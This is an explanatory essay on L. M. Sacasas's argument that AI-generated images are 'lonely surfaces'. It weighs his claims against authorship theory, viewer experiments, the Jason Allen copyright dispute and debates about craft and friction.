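# L. M. Sacasas's critique of AI-generated images and synthetic media

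## Who is L. M. Sacasas, and what has he written about AI-generated images?

L. M. (Michael) Sacasas writes *The Convivial Society*, a newsletter about technology, culture and the moral life. Since 2022 he has argued that AI-generated images isolate the people who look at them, because a viewer who looks for another person in such an image finds nobody there. He has since extended this criticism to generated video, music and text, together called synthetic media. His criticism also covers slop, the common word since about 2024 for generated material published in bulk with little care.

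Sacasas came to the subject through theology. In *Achieving independence for the sake of mutual interdependence*, he told his interviewer, Sam, that during his theological education he read the sociologist Craig Gay on why people fail to live by the beliefs they profess. Gay suggested that economic, political and technological structures form people's habits before they have thought about the matter. Sacasas began to study technology because he wanted to close this gap between belief and practice in his own life. He later read Alasdair MacIntyre on the virtues, and media theorists such as Marshall McLuhan and Neil Postman. This history helps explain why he writes little about whether generated images are any good and much more about how living among them affects people.

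By 2020, he was associate director of the Christian Study Center of Gainesville, Florida, and was writing essays for The New Atlantis. He has since become the center's executive director. In his description of the newsletter, which Newsletterly's *The Convivial Society* reproduces, he calls himself an independent scholar and promises "no hot takes". The newsletter is free to read, and some readers pay to support it. He is also slow to prescribe, and told Sam that he prefers to raise questions because the rush to an answer is part of what troubles him.

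### What he takes from Illich and Ellul

The newsletter's title combines the titles of *Tools for Conviviality*, by the Austrian-born priest and social critic Ivan Illich, and *The Technological Society*, by the French sociologist Jacques Ellul. Sacasas uses "convivial society" to mean the opposite of Ellul's technological society.

Illich (1973), in *Tools for Conviviality*, defined conviviality as "individual freedom realized in personal interdependence". A convivial tool lets its users shape their surroundings according to their own vision. Brake, in *The Anti-conviviality of Generative AI*, reduces Illich's concern to a question of control: whether the user directs the tool or is directed by it, and through it by its creator. Sacasas likes to explain the difference with navigation. A GPS device makes each trip easier, but the driver eventually cannot get across town without it, whereas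 travellers who keep using a map and compass, which take more effort at first, learn to find the way.

Sacasas takes from Illich the idea that a tool should extend people's own powers. It is not obvious that an image generator fails that test, since it gives someone who cannot draw some power to make a picture of anything. The GPS example suggests Sacasas would reply that the powers that count are the ones a person still has when the device is switched off.

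Sacasas takes from Ellul an account of why people stop asking such questions. Greenhalgh, in *what I dislike about AI isn't the tech*, points out that Ellul criticised "technique" more than technology, and that technique is broader than any tool. Sacasas collected passages from Ellul under this heading on his earlier blog, and The Frailest Thing's *Destructive Scale* includes a gloss by the scholar James Fowler, who describes technique as the habit of organising everything to run as efficiently as possible. Ellul thought that such means follow their own laws and no longer serve ends that anyone has chosen. Efficiency becomes the measure of everything, including activities that are valuable for other reasons.

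Drawing is one of those activities. Sacasas imagines his child handing him a rough picture of their living room. DALL-E could have produced a far glossier one in seconds, so by Ellul's measure the child has wasted an afternoon. Sacasas thinks it would be absurd to tell her so, because she enjoyed making the picture and will acquire a skill if she keeps at it. He told Sam that we should ask what it is good for a human being to do, even where a machine does it better.

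### How the generators work, and what changed after 2022

A text-to-image generator is a program, such as DALL-E or Midjourney, that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. DALL-E 2 and many of its rivals use a method called diffusion. Developers collect a very large number of captioned pictures, mostly from the web. They gradually add random noise to each picture until only static remains, and they train a neural network to reverse the process. The network receives a partly noisy picture with its caption and estimates which part is noise. After enough training, it can do this for captions that were not in its training data. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure static, and the network uses the prompt to estimate the noise in it. The program removes a little of that noise and repeats the step, often dozens of times, until a picture has formed. Because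 the starting static is different each time, one prompt can produce any number of pictures. Many generators also make each estimate twice, with and without the prompt, and exaggerate the difference, which makes the pictures match the prompt more closely but vary less.

AI image generators therefore depend on the stock of earlier pictures. *Is Generative AI in Aesthetics Really New? (2025)* describes them as producing versions and combinations of existing images, including their details, styles and themes. In *Artificial Aesthetics*, the media theorist Manovich thinks they continue a development that began with the digital media algorithms of the 1970s and included the painting software of the 1990s, which imitated brushes and canvas. This seems right as a history of software, but it leaves out what matters most to Sacasas, that a person using a 1990s paint program still placed every stroke.

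Two events in 2022 brought AI-generated images to Sacasas's attention. The first was the public release of image generators. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 in April and dropped its waiting list in September, and Midjourney opened to the public in July. Then, at the end of August, Jason Allen won first prize in a digital art category at the Colorado State Fair with "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial", a picture he had made with Midjourney. The prize started a public dispute over whether such a picture should compete with other people's work. When Sacasas wrote about generated images that winter, in *Lonely Surfaces (Audio Version)*, he discussed Allen's picture alongside Rembrandt's "The Anatomy Lesson of Dr Nicolaes Tulp" and Bruegel's "Harvesters".

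The generators of that year made single still pictures and often got hands and lettering wrong. By the start of 2026, one person could make a whole music video. ArtsJournal's *dont forget my old soul* (2026) presents one whose creator produced the images with Midjourney, animated them with Google's Veo 3, which was then eight months old, and generated the song with Suno, a music program. Only the lyrics were the creator's own. The barriers to making text, sound and video have fallen along with those to making pictures, according to Columbia SIPA Institute of Global Politics' *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (2026), a record of a March 2026 meeting of experts.

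The complaints have changed with the technology. In 2022 people laughed at hands with six fingers. The critic Doug McLennan, whom ArtsJournal quotes beside the video, objects to the "too-perfect video" and to images he finds emotionally empty. A reader named Nancy commented underneath that this might be the piece to nudge her out of her resistance to AI. Sacasas's argument never depended on errors like extra fingers, and he granted from the start that generated pictures can startle and surprise. Improvements in the models therefore don't refute his argument, though they make it more likely that a viewer will be moved by a picture before learning where it came from.

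### The texts, from 2022 to 2026

In the summer of 2022, Sacasas published the earliest relevant piece, "We Are Not Living in a Simulation, We Are Living In the Past", which offered seven deliberately incautious theses about the internet rather than images. The technologist Berjon reproduces and replies to all of them in *Retrofuturism*. The first thesis is that "on the internet, we are always living in the past", and the others develop the idea that online life keeps rearranging records of what has already happened. Sacasas could apply this idea to image generators a few months later, since they too work from stored records of the past.

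"Lonely Surfaces: On AI-generated Images" is Sacasas's central text on the subject. It appeared in December 2022 or just before. TuneIn's list of recordings for *The Convivial Society* dates the audio version to 14 December, and Sacasas says there that the written essay went out in the previous instalment. The fullest account of the essay comes from NAB Amplify, a broadcasting trade site, which quotes it at length. In the quoted passages, Sacasas argues that a generated image can catch the eye and make a viewer want to know more but has no depth to explore, whereas a painting rewards longer attention because another mind went into it.

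In the passages NAB Amplify quotes from the essay, Sacasas writes about meeting another person who has lived in the same world as the viewer, and hardly mentions toil. Yet NAB Amplify sums up the essay as saying that without the "blood, sweat and tears" of artists there is no culture worth having. The difference matters for any test of his argument, because a quick sketch takes little effort but is still made by a person.

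He returned to generated media in the first days of January 2025. *The Cat in the Tree* (Sacasas, 2025) describes what set him thinking. On the morning of New Year's Eve, he saw a post in his feeds about a music video full of whimsical creatures, faintly in the style of the film director Tim Burton. The post's writer could tell that the video was made with AI and still thought it had a certain aesthetic integrity, but then discovered that the music and lyrics were generated too.

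That afternoon Sacasas found what he took to be the answer to the question the video had raised. Judging by readers' comments at The Convivial Society, he was walking with his daughters when he saw a cat in an oak tree, and the sight delighted them. One of those readers, who often paints cats in trees, thanked him for describing a moment that the painter rarely gets to see. The essay moved from museum pictures to a small, anonymous act of making, and presented art as one side of a conversation. This helps his argument because it no longer depends on artists like Rembrandt. If only masterpieces offered an encounter with another mind, most human pictures would fail the test along with the generated ones.

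Sacasas's tone had sharpened by the summer of 2026. He had described himself to Sam as a temperate person drawn to radical authors, but on 22 June he introduced a new instalment, *Your AI Is Not a Tool*, as "mildly intemperate". In it he argues that AI is an environment that affects people however carefully they use it. He draws on Illich's later view that the age of tools had given way to an age of systems. People cannot step outside a system as they can put down a tool. The essay is about AI in general, but Sacasas quotes Illich's remark from the 1990s that people submit to degraded pictures and sounds to numb the pain of having lost touch with reality.

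If he is right, the map-and-GPS test is no longer much use, because it assumes the user can choose between the two. But his evidence is thin. He offers a message from a reader at a very large company, which he himself calls anecdotal, a lunchtime conversation with a computer scientist, and another writer's discussion of two studies.

"Feeding on Illusions" followed two instalments later, probably in early July, since he was then publishing about once a week. The title comes from a novel by Ursula Le Guin in which a wizard says he could conjure up a supper, but anyone who eats illusions ends up hungrier than before. The writer Mandy Brown had applied the scene to slop, and Sacasas takes up the comparison. He thinks the scene captures the experience "better than an elaborate analysis or argument". This is typical of his work, which appeals to what readers already feel after an hour of scrolling.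 He also reprints a passage from "Lonely Surfaces" with its argument unchanged, three and a half years and several generations of software later.

Sacasas adds a concern with what lasts. He borrows the philosopher Hannah Arendt's idea of a "world", the lasting objects, traditions and communities that people share, and he says that people help build it whenever they make something for one another. He ends by discussing an article by the Dutch type foundry Mass-Driver. The article traces the serif to Roman signwriters, and the thick and thin strokes of modern letters to the discomfort of turning a brush in the hand.

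Since 2022, Sacasas has been asking whom a viewer meets in a picture that nobody painted, and most of his case depends on this question. The examples of the child's drawing and the signwriter's wrist raise a separate question about what making a thing requires of its maker, and whether writing a prompt requires enough. The example of the conjured supper raises the question of what happens to people's attention when there are always more pictures than anyone could look at properly.

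## Why does Sacasas call AI-generated images lonely?

In 2026, Sacasas recalled that the first generated images had struck him as isolating. In "Lonely Surfaces," he explains that feeling, starting with what happens when someone looks at an ordinary painting.

In a passage that NAB Amplify quotes, Sacasas writes that what a viewer finds in a picture like Rembrandt's "Anatomy Lesson" "is not merely technical virtuosity, it is another mind". Rembrandt painted the picture in 1632 for the surgeons' guild of Amsterdam. Dr Tulp lifts the tendons of a dead man's forearm with forceps, while seven other men crowd round him. A viewer may begin by admiring the collars and the shine on the metal, and then wonder why so much of the light falls on the corpse, a thief whom the city had just hanged, when the surgeons were paying for the painting.

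The question about the light makes sense because Rembrandt could have had a reason for it that a viewer could probably understand. Rembrandt had seen dead bodies, and he knew what it was like to be paid by people who wanted to look impressive. Sacasas describes the maker of a work as "someone with whom I have shared a world", whose experience is "at least partly intelligible to me".

A viewer may share only part of an artist's world. A writer in The Art Newspaper (2025) points out that probably most of the National Gallery's pictures from before the 18th century were meant for religious settings, where the first viewers understood them through deep beliefs. Visitors without those beliefs can find the pictures puzzling or even off-putting. A modern atheist may well have less in common with Giovanni Bellini than with someone who typed an image prompt last week. But the same writer's most moving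 experience of art came when the priest of the Frari church in Venice showed them Bellini's 1488 triptych, which the priest still saw first as an image of Christ. Study or the right company can reduce the distance between viewer and artist because a person made the picture.

Sacasas thinks a viewer can ask what the maker of a picture intended, and that asking is "putting a question to another person". He does not think that the picture means whatever its maker intended. A question about why Rembrandt lit the corpse as he did is about Rembrandt, even if he worked by instinct or failed to get the effect he wanted.

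Bruegel's "The Harvesters" (1565) illustrates roughly what Sacasas means by depth, because a viewer who keeps looking finds more that Bruegel chose to include. Sacasas posted a detail from the painting, and then the whole, with the audio version of the essay. The whole painting shows a broad yellow wheatfield with some peasants eating under a tree, but a closer look reveals tiny people bathing in a pond and villagers throwing sticks at a bird, each of whom Bruegel decided to put there.

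Jason Allen's "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial" raises the same sort of question. It shows robed figures in a dim, ornate hall, facing a huge round window full of light, and a viewer may wonder who they are and what they are looking at. The program made the picture by removing noise, and had no view about the figures at any point. Allen can describe the prompts he used, but Sacasas compares such explanations to talking only about the shape of a brush or the chemistry of paint. He concludes that there are "surfaces that may arouse a desire to know more deeply" but cannot satisfy it. NAB Amplify also puts in quotation marks a stronger claim, that without a connection to another person there is nothing but loneliness and art loses its purpose. That passage reads like the article's own summary, and Sacasas's argument doesn't depend on it.

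Dan Cohen, a blogger whom NAB Amplify quotes alongside Sacasas, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He thinks the tools are designed to meet expectations, whereas the best art resists easy consumption. Better models might overcome Cohen's objection, but not Sacasas's.

Still, something can reward close study even if nobody made it, as coral reefs do for the biologists who spend whole careers looking at them. A generated image may therefore have some kinds of depth, but it lacks the kind a viewer finds by asking what someone intended. I think Sacasas needs this narrower claim, which also better explains the word "lonely". Unlike a reef, Allen's picture has costumes, a composition and a focal point, the usual signs that someone wanted to show us something, so its viewer expects to find a person behind it and finds no one.

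### The cat in the oak tree

In the music video that prompted the 2025 essay, an odd eye-like sphere kept appearing as decoration on the creatures. Sacasas would have shared the video with his readers, but he couldn't find it again and wasn't sure which platform he had been using.

The cat Sacasas came upon that afternoon was almost certainly an artwork rather than a live animal. A stranger seems to have made it and left it outdoors in an oak for anyone who happened to pass. In the comments at The Convivial Society, one reader calls it "weathered" and hopes that it is proof of "human contact truly made". A reader who paints cats in trees describes the work as an attempt to communicate with people the painter can't identify. None of the commenters mentions whether this cat was painted on the trunk or was a figure fixed among the branches.

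Sacasas contrasts the video with the cat, hoping to illuminate "the difference between a creative human act and AI generated content". He sees art as a conversation, which whoever made the cat began and he and his daughters joined by being delighted. Another reader compares being interested in AI art to thinking a robot bartender is cool and forgetting that the point was to have a human on the other side of the bar.

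The cat changes the argument of "Lonely Surfaces" more than it may appear to, because it has hardly any of the depth of Bruegel's "Harvesters". People see it, laugh, and walk on. But like Bruegel, whoever made the cat expected somebody to look at it. If the cat is a good example, what matters is that a person made the image, however little depth it has.

The comparison is unfair to the video. Sacasas watched it while scrolling aimlessly but saw the other scene on a walk with his children, which would make almost anything more delightful. One of his readers suggests a better test without quite meaning to. In this scenario, augmented-reality glasses use what they have recorded about a man's habits to make a cat appear in an oak tree just as he walks by. The question is what would be missing if his daughters laughed just as much.

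### Does a picture need an author?

Many critics would answer that nothing is missing. In "The Intentional Fallacy" (1946), W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley argued that an author's intention is neither available nor desirable as a standard for judging whether a poem succeeds. Roland Barthes went further in "The Death of the Author" (1967), describing a text as a tissue of quotations, drawn from the whole of culture, that comes together only in its reader. That description now brings image generators to mind, and if Barthes is right, Allen's picture is no worse off than Rembrandt's.

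Wimsatt and Beardsley are easier to answer than Barthes. They wrote about how to judge a poem, and Sacasas can accept everything they say about that because he is asking what it is like to look at a picture and wonder about it. Barthes, however, denies that there is anybody behind the text for a reader to meet.

The story of Ern Malley supports Barthes's view. In the 1940s the Australian poets James McAuley and Harold Stewart invented a dead poet called Malley and assembled deliberate nonsense as his work to embarrass a modernist editor. Readers have been finding good lines in the poems ever since. Contemporary Art Stavanger quotes the critic Lehman as saying that Malley "escaped the control of his creators", and its writer is tempted to see the same independence in "Pseudomnesia: The Electrician", Boris Eldagsen's AI-generated portrait of two women in the style of an old photograph.

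The best reply I know of comes from the critic in Active Archives' *Critical Reflections*, who works much as Barthes recommends. The critic questions the work and leaves out the artist, on the assumption that the work is "the site of the thinking", but also admits that objects don't think, so any thinking found in a work must be the artist's or the critic's. In the case of the Malley poems, perhaps McAuley and Stewart wrote better when they weren't trying, which is still a question about the artists. With a generated picture, leaving aside whatever the prompter contributed, there is no artist, and all the thinking is the viewer's. The viewer supplies both the question and the answer and is therefore alone with the picture, which was Sacasas's complaint.

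A generated image may also involve the people who made the images in its training data. In *What Do AI-Generated Images Want?*, Wasielewski (2025) borrows a question from the theorist W. J. T. Mitchell, who set aside makers' motives and asked what pictures themselves want, and she argues that generated images are fundamentally abstract. Studying Allen's picture in this way could show how people have generally painted grand halls, which would be a real discovery about human beings. But that discovery would be about a very large number of pictures at once, and none of their makers chose to put these figures in front of this window.

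The same difficulty appears in how style relates to subject. A writer in The Hedgehog Review (2023) thinks that meaning forms between what the artist brought and what the viewer brings. In generated images, the writer thinks, the connection between a subject and its technique is "optional, arbitrary, and easily swappable". For example, anyone can ask for the same surgeons as a cartoon. In Rembrandt's painting, the light on the corpse is both a technique and part of what he had to say about the dead man.

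Sacasas's argument requires only that a viewer can wonder about the person who made an image, even if that person's identity is disputed. The critic at Haberarts' *Not Just Looking* discusses a painting in the Frick Collection that a committee of experts stopped accepting as a Rembrandt, and holds that attributions matter even though an artist's intentions can't fully explain a work. If Rembrandt didn't paint it, a viewer can still wonder about whoever did.

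His account of art as conversation is more open to objection. One reader of "The Cat in the Tree" objected that the earliest known art, in caves, was mostly in places where its makers can't have expected anyone to see it. The reader mentions the theory that people painted successful hunts as magic to bring them about, but acknowledges that it is speculative and that the paintings may have been meant for a close community. If some painter did work alone for nobody, the 2022 argument would still hold, because a visitor today who sees a hand outlined on the rock immediately wonders whose it was. But such a painter would contradict a claim Sacasas added in 2026, that an act of creation "is elicited by the existence of the other who is to receive it". He could count spirits or the hunted animals as receivers, but it would be simpler to give up the claim. The reader doesn't think AI makes art either,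 arguing that it makes nothing until somebody tells it to.

### What viewers can tell, and what labels do to them

The family laughing at a projected cat has real counterparts. In late 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten posted 50 pictures and asked readers which ones a human had made. People had made 24 of them, from fifteenth-century panels to digital illustrations. The other 26 were AI-generated, and the organiser had screened out any with obvious defects such as malformed hands. More than 11,000 people took part, and the median score was 60%, where guessing would give 50%. *Beyond ethics and aesthetics* reports that van Hees and colleagues (2025) also found that viewers did better than chance. Viewers could therefore still detect a difference, but it was small.

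In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reanalysed the answers to study people's favourites. Of the 9,152 respondents who had both named a favourite and judged its origin, 76.6% believed that a human had made it. Only 54.6% of other respondents believed this of the same pictures. After allowing for how human each picture looked and how readily each respondent answered "human", they put the difference at 22.1 percentage points. It was almost the same for AI-made favourites (21.8) as for human-made ones (22.4). The most popular picture, a café by a river, was AI-generated, but 69% of respondents thought a person had made it. Even among those with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% picked an AI-generated favourite, and four fifths of that group thought it was human work.

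This is a problem for the step in Sacasas's argument where a viewer finds another mind in a painting, because people evidently find one whether or not it is there. It is a bigger problem for his claim in "Feeding on Illusions" that we recognise a simulation as an illusion chiefly by attending to our own experience afterwards, since thousands of people did so and got it wrong.

The test drew only on readers of one blog and used pictures chosen to be difficult. People also named a favourite only after judging all 50, so they may have chosen from those they had already decided were human. Chen and colleagues therefore reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated poems before guessing who wrote them. For each extra point on a seven-point scale, readers were 11.5 percentage points more likely to call a poem human, even though they rated ChatGPT's poems higher than those of Shakespeare and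 the other poets. Sacasas's claim is about what happens when people keep looking at an image or come back to it, which neither study tested.

He also has a better reply, which is that being moved is different from meeting someone. If a woman treasures a pen friend's letters and then learns that a program wrote them, her pleasure was real, but she has still lost the friend. The favourites even fit this view, since people who hope to find a person in what they love would tend to assume that one is there, though Chen and colleagues can't separate that explanation from several others. They also cite an experiment in which viewers rated an image without knowing its origin and thought less of it once they learned that AI had made it.

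If the woman was already without a friend while she was happily reading, then she could be lonely without feeling it. That seems to me a reasonable way to talk about people who have been deceived. But if Sacasas accepts this reply, he can't treat the isolation he felt in 2022 as evidence, because he would have been just as alone had he felt nothing.

In *Where does the bias begin?*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how viewers respond to a painting when they do have a belief about who made it. Every painting in their three experiments was AI-generated, and they used only ones that people could not reliably identify as AI-generated. In the first experiment, 65 people saw 20 pairs of paintings, one labelled as human work and the other as AI, and rated how much they liked each painting out of seven. The same paintings averaged 5.29 under the human label and 4.87 under the AI label, a small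 to medium effect (d = −0.42). Showing the two labels side by side probably enlarged the effect.

The second experiment comes closest to Sacasas's contrast between surface and depth. Half of the 126 participants saw each painting for half a second while holding a four-digit number in mind. The others looked for at least five seconds and thought about what the painting might mean. The hurried group rated paintings labeled "human" 0.11 points higher than those labeled "AI", and the slower group rated them 0.45 points higher. The gap was wider mainly because the slower group gave "AI" paintings lower ratings, 4.79 compared with 5.27. Its ratings of "human" paintings were also slightly lower, 5.24 compared with 5.39.

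So people care a good deal about who made a picture when they look for a meaning in it, but hardly at all when they only glance. This supports Sacasas's claim that a viewer who wonders about a picture is wondering about a person. It doesn't support the claim that generated images have no depth, because the pictures under the two labels were the same, and the "human" ones held up under a longer look although no human had painted them. The label effect shows that beliefs about origin matter to viewers, but it doesn't show whether the image itself has depth. The instructions may also have contributed to the result, since they told the slower group to consider "the intended creative meaning", which is an odd thing to look for in a picture labelled as a machine's.

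Wang and colleagues gave some of the 127 participants in the third experiment about 30 words on what each painting showed and might suggest, without mentioning any creator. The gap between the labels fell from 0.40 to 0.12. The texts helped mainly by making the pictures more interesting and hardly changed how pleasant people found them. This agrees with earlier work on human art. According to *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, facts such as an artist's intended message add more to non-experts' understanding and interest than to their pleasure.

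GPT-4 wrote the captions and the researchers then edited them, which is awkward for Sacasas's argument. A generated caption gave viewers some of what he says a generated picture can't provide. He might answer that viewers thought a curator had written the caption, and so believed they were in another person's company again. The researchers didn't ask viewers whether they thought this, or measure whether they sensed an intention behind the paintings.

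Outland's *Holographic Media* reports a forecast by David Rudnick that people who grow up surrounded by mostly AI-generated images will value an image for itself and not for its author. If he is right, labeling an image as AI-generated should matter less to viewers as that generation comes of age. The participants in Wang and colleagues' experiments still rated a painting lower when the label credited it to AI. They were mostly in their early twenties, so many first saw generated pictures as students or in their last years at school.

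## Is prompting a craft, and does it matter that a model has no body?

Jason Allen could reply to anyone who finds no person behind "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial" that he made it. He chose the subject, kept trying until he got a picture he liked, and then fixed its flaws. If that makes him the artist, a viewer who wonders about the robed figures is wondering about Allen, and there is a person behind the picture just as there is behind a photograph.

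The details of how Allen made the picture are public because he applied to register its copyright in September 2022, about three weeks after his prize. He named himself as the sole author and didn't mention AI. The US Copyright Office learned from press coverage that he had used Midjourney and asked him how. According to the Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), he answered that he had entered prompts at least 624 times. Midjourney produces four pictures for each prompt, so he must have looked at about 2,500. He picked one, had the program make four variations on it, and chose one of those. Then he enlarged it, retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it again with another program. The law firm Romano Law, summarising his court filings, puts the work at more than 100 hours.

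Allen said his prompts covered things like the subject, tone, colours, composition and era, but he wouldn't share the wording. He compared sharing it to explaining a magic trick, which "seems far less impressive" once people know how it works.

The Office was willing to consider registering Allen's own changes if he gave up any claim to the underlying Midjourney picture. He declined, and it refused his application in December 2022 and twice more in 2023. He sued in September 2024, and both sides have since asked the judge to decide the case without a trial. McBrayer's *Generative AI, Human Inputs, and Copyright Protection* predicted a ruling by the end of September 2026, but the court appears not to have ruled by early December. In a separate case, the Supreme Court has declined to hear an appeal by an inventor who named his AI system as the author of a picture. Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting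 Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) treats that as settling that a machine can't be an author. Allen's case concerns whether a person who prompts a machine can be the author of the resulting picture.

### How much of the picture did Allen decide?

Copyright is only a rough guide to Sacasas's question, since the Copyright Office doesn't judge whether a picture is good. But both he and the Office ask who decided what is on the picture's surface, and neither gives much weight to effort. *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports on a legal fight over Tung Tung Sahur, an internet character that looks like a cartoon stick and took seven prompts to make. Allen entered about ninety times as many prompts, but that number alone doesn't give him a stronger claim to have made his picture.

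The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) concludes that prompts alone don't give people enough control over the result, at least with the tools generally available that January. Its example is a picture of a cat smoking a pipe and reading a newspaper, which Google's Gemini made from a prompt. Boucher's *Red Teaming AI Copyright with Art* (2025) points out that Gemini didn't follow some of the instructions and gave the cat a human hand. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* notes that the prompt also didn't specify the cat's breed, pose or expression. In a passage quoted by the National Law Review, the Office compares revising a prompt to rolling the dice again.

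The Office takes the same view of Allen's 624 attempts. Its lawyers see no sign that the first 623 influenced how Midjourney handled the last, and they say he could only accept or reject each picture whole. That is a little unfair to Allen, because the earlier attempts must have influenced him. He presumably learned which words worked, and in that sense prompting is a skill. But someone can be skilled at getting good pictures out of a program without deciding much of what is in them.

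Allen's best argument is the comparison with photography. In 1884 the Supreme Court heard a dispute over Napoleon Sarony's portrait of Oscar Wilde. The firm that had copied it argued that photographs are the work of a machine, but the Court sided with Sarony because he had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and draperies, and arranged the light. Hardly anyone would make the firm's argument now, but it persisted after the ruling. Spike's *Machina Lucida*, an essay defending artists who use AI, quotes a critic who wrote in 1897 that a photographer "starts a machine and the machine makes the picture for him".

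No photographer decides everything in a picture, either. Someone taking a street scene may not notice a man crossing the road in the background. If details that nobody chose were enough to make an image lonely, most photographs would be lonely. Sacasas can reply that the man really was crossing the road, in a street where the photographer also stood, so even this accident belongs to a world that the photographer and the viewer share. The accidents in Allen's picture came from random static and patterns in millions of other pictures. The history of photography shows that using a machine needn't remove the person from a picture, but Allen still has to show how much of himself his prompts put in.

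### A patron without a painter

NAB Amplify reports that Sacasas likens artists' accounts of their prompts to talk about brushes and paint. He is wrong in one respect, because a prompt describes what someone wanted to see, while the shape of a brush reveals nothing about what a painter wanted to show. A viewer can put questions to another person, such as why Allen wanted that era and mood, or why he chose this picture from 2,500.

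The comparison works better for the details. The U.S. Copyright Office notes that Allen never claimed to have specified the number of people, their dresses or where the light comes from. If a viewer asks why there are so many figures, Allen can say only that he liked the picture that had them. He is like the surgeons' guild that paid for "The Anatomy Lesson". The guild could say what it had wanted and whether it was satisfied, but only Rembrandt could have explained the light on the corpse. Allen's picture has a patron but no painter, which mostly vindicates Sacasas, although it does mean there is a person behind the picture.

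Allen's remark about the magic trick doesn't help his case. He seems to have expected people to think less of the picture once they knew his prompt, but learning why a painter did something usually makes a painting more interesting.

Some artists do much more than Allen did. Spike argues that critics judge the medium by its laziest products, which it compares to judging photography by the photos people take to remember where they parked. One of its examples is Daryl Anselmo, a former art director whose videos show things turning into liquids, such as soapy creatures coming out of a bathroom wall. He starts with an idea and works out which models to use, how many steps of noise removal to run, and whether to train an add-on that adjusts the style. He has also developed a way to apply different prompts to different parts of an image, and he may make hundreds of versions of a video before choosing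 one. A viewer puzzled by the soap creatures can sensibly ask what Anselmo was trying to do. Even the Copyright Office thinks that a person who selects and regenerates parts of an image can sometimes be its author, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2025).

Jon Rafman, another of Spike's examples, makes what look like television programmes in which a person turns into a rubbish bag and a winged deer flies past smoking a cigarette. Most users would throw such failures away, but Rafman keeps them because they reveal how the technology works, a choice that viewers can think about.

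Sacasas's main example won a prize, so it would be unfair to accuse him of choosing the laziest use of AI. But his claim about AI-generated images in general doesn't fit Anselmo or Rafman, and is more convincing when limited to images in which nobody decided very much. The Spike essay gives him some support. It recommends interpreting AI images through the technical mechanisms that produced them, so that a practised viewer can recognise a particular model from its visual quirks. This is very close to discussing the chemistry of the paint, because it explains how a soap creature came to look as it does but not why anyone wanted one.

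### The signwriter's wrist

Chance played a large part in Jackson Pollock's paintings too, but the Copyright Office treats them as copyrightable, according to another article in the National Law Review. The Office's report explains that Pollock chose the colours, the layers and where each addition went, and carried out those choices with his own physical movements. The body matters for a different reason in "Feeding on Illusions".

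Sacasas quotes "From human hands", in which the Dutch type foundry Mass-Driver explains why it will never use AI to design or produce its typefaces. Its main example is a Roman signwriter with a flat brush, which leaves a broad line when it moves across its edge and a thin one when it moves along it. To paint a capital A with equally thick legs, the signwriter would have had to turn the brush for each leg, which is uncomfortable for the wrist. Holding the brush at one angle was easier, and it made the right leg thick and the left leg thin. The signwriter also made a short horizontal flick at the start and end of each line to keep it clean, and this flick became the serif. The capital A in most books still has the uneven legs and the serifs.

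Historians have disagreed about the origin of the serif. Many used to credit it to the stonecutter's chisel, but in the 1960s Edward Catich, an American priest who had worked as a sign painter, made the best-known case for the brush. Both tools were worked by hand, so Mass-Driver's claim that inherited forms carry traces of bodies seems safe. Sacasas adds that the signwriter's idea came out of "bodily limits and constraints to which I can relate".

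But this can't distinguish human work from generated work, because a copied serif has the same history whether a person or a machine copies it. The maker of Mixfont, a program that generates typefaces, has posted a quiz called *Can you tell the difference between AI-generated vs human-made fonts?* and reasons that if professional type designers find it hard, other people will too. Machines also leave traces. Typewriters moved the paper the same distance for every letter, so their designers had to stretch the i and squash the m. DJR's *Font of the Month Club* observes that such technical limits often outlast the technology, and people now choose typefaces with equal-width letters where nothing requires them.

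Friction is the resistance a maker meets from materials, tools and the body. Mass-Driver makes the bolder claim that "if we don't experience the friction, we will never change the work." It says ChatGPT won't invent a new calligraphy technique because "it has no wrists to feel uncomfortable". Sacasas quotes this with approval, but "never" is too strong. The signwriter is a good example of friction leading to something new, but it is only one example, and it comes from a firm that sells human-drawn typefaces.

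People who use generators meet resistance too. In 2022 Postrel, in *AI Images, Status & Culture, and Some News*, described trying to get pictures of cooling towers with murals painted on them. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, had trouble distinguishing a mural on a tower from a mural in one or of one. Anselmo's method of prompting each part of an image separately looks like a response to this kind of difficulty. If so, friction led to a new technique even though the model has no body, because Anselmo has one. The important question is whether the resistance a person meets can shape the work. The signwriter's discomfort changed the shape of the letter, but the figures in Allen's opera house would look the same however much his wrists ached after 100 hours at a keyboard.

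The case against generators contains a tension. The Copyright Office's lawyers acknowledge that models released since early 2025 let people edit a picture by asking for changes in plain English. As programs follow instructions more closely, the person prompting decides more of the picture and so becomes more fully its author, which weakens the objection to Allen. But that person also meets less resistance, which strengthens Mass-Driver's objection, because a program that followed instructions exactly might never give its user a reason to change their mind.

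The philosopher Albert Borgmann gives a more general account of what people lose when a tool removes friction. A device, in his sense, supplies something such as heat or music without demanding skill, strength or attention, and people soon forget the practices it replaced, such as building a fire or playing music together. Hildebrand, in *Preserving Meaning in an Age of Algorithms and AI*, fears that generative AI will do this to inquiry and art. Hildebrand also accepts that many devices replaced work that was difficult and harmful, and that almost nobody regrets the calculator. So friction is worth keeping only in some activities, and showing that drawing is one of them takes a further argument.

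Sacasas would draw that argument from his view of human limits. He thinks much depends on whether we see them as obstacles or as "the very conditions of our flourishing", and he ends with lines from "A Prayer for Limits" by Matthew Battles, in which limits give force to compassion. This is a moral and religious conviction, and the history of the serif can't establish it, because an uncomfortable wrist may have given the Roman alphabet its thick and thin strokes, but many others have led only to injury.

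The conviction is hardest to defend to people who can't make pictures any other way. For someone who is paralysed and types with their eyes, a generator may be the only way to show other people an image, and it would be cruel to tell them they are better off without it. Sacasas needn't say that. He could ask whether a tool takes away a practice that would have been good for this particular person. For Sacasas's daughter and her drawing of the living room, the answer is probably yes.

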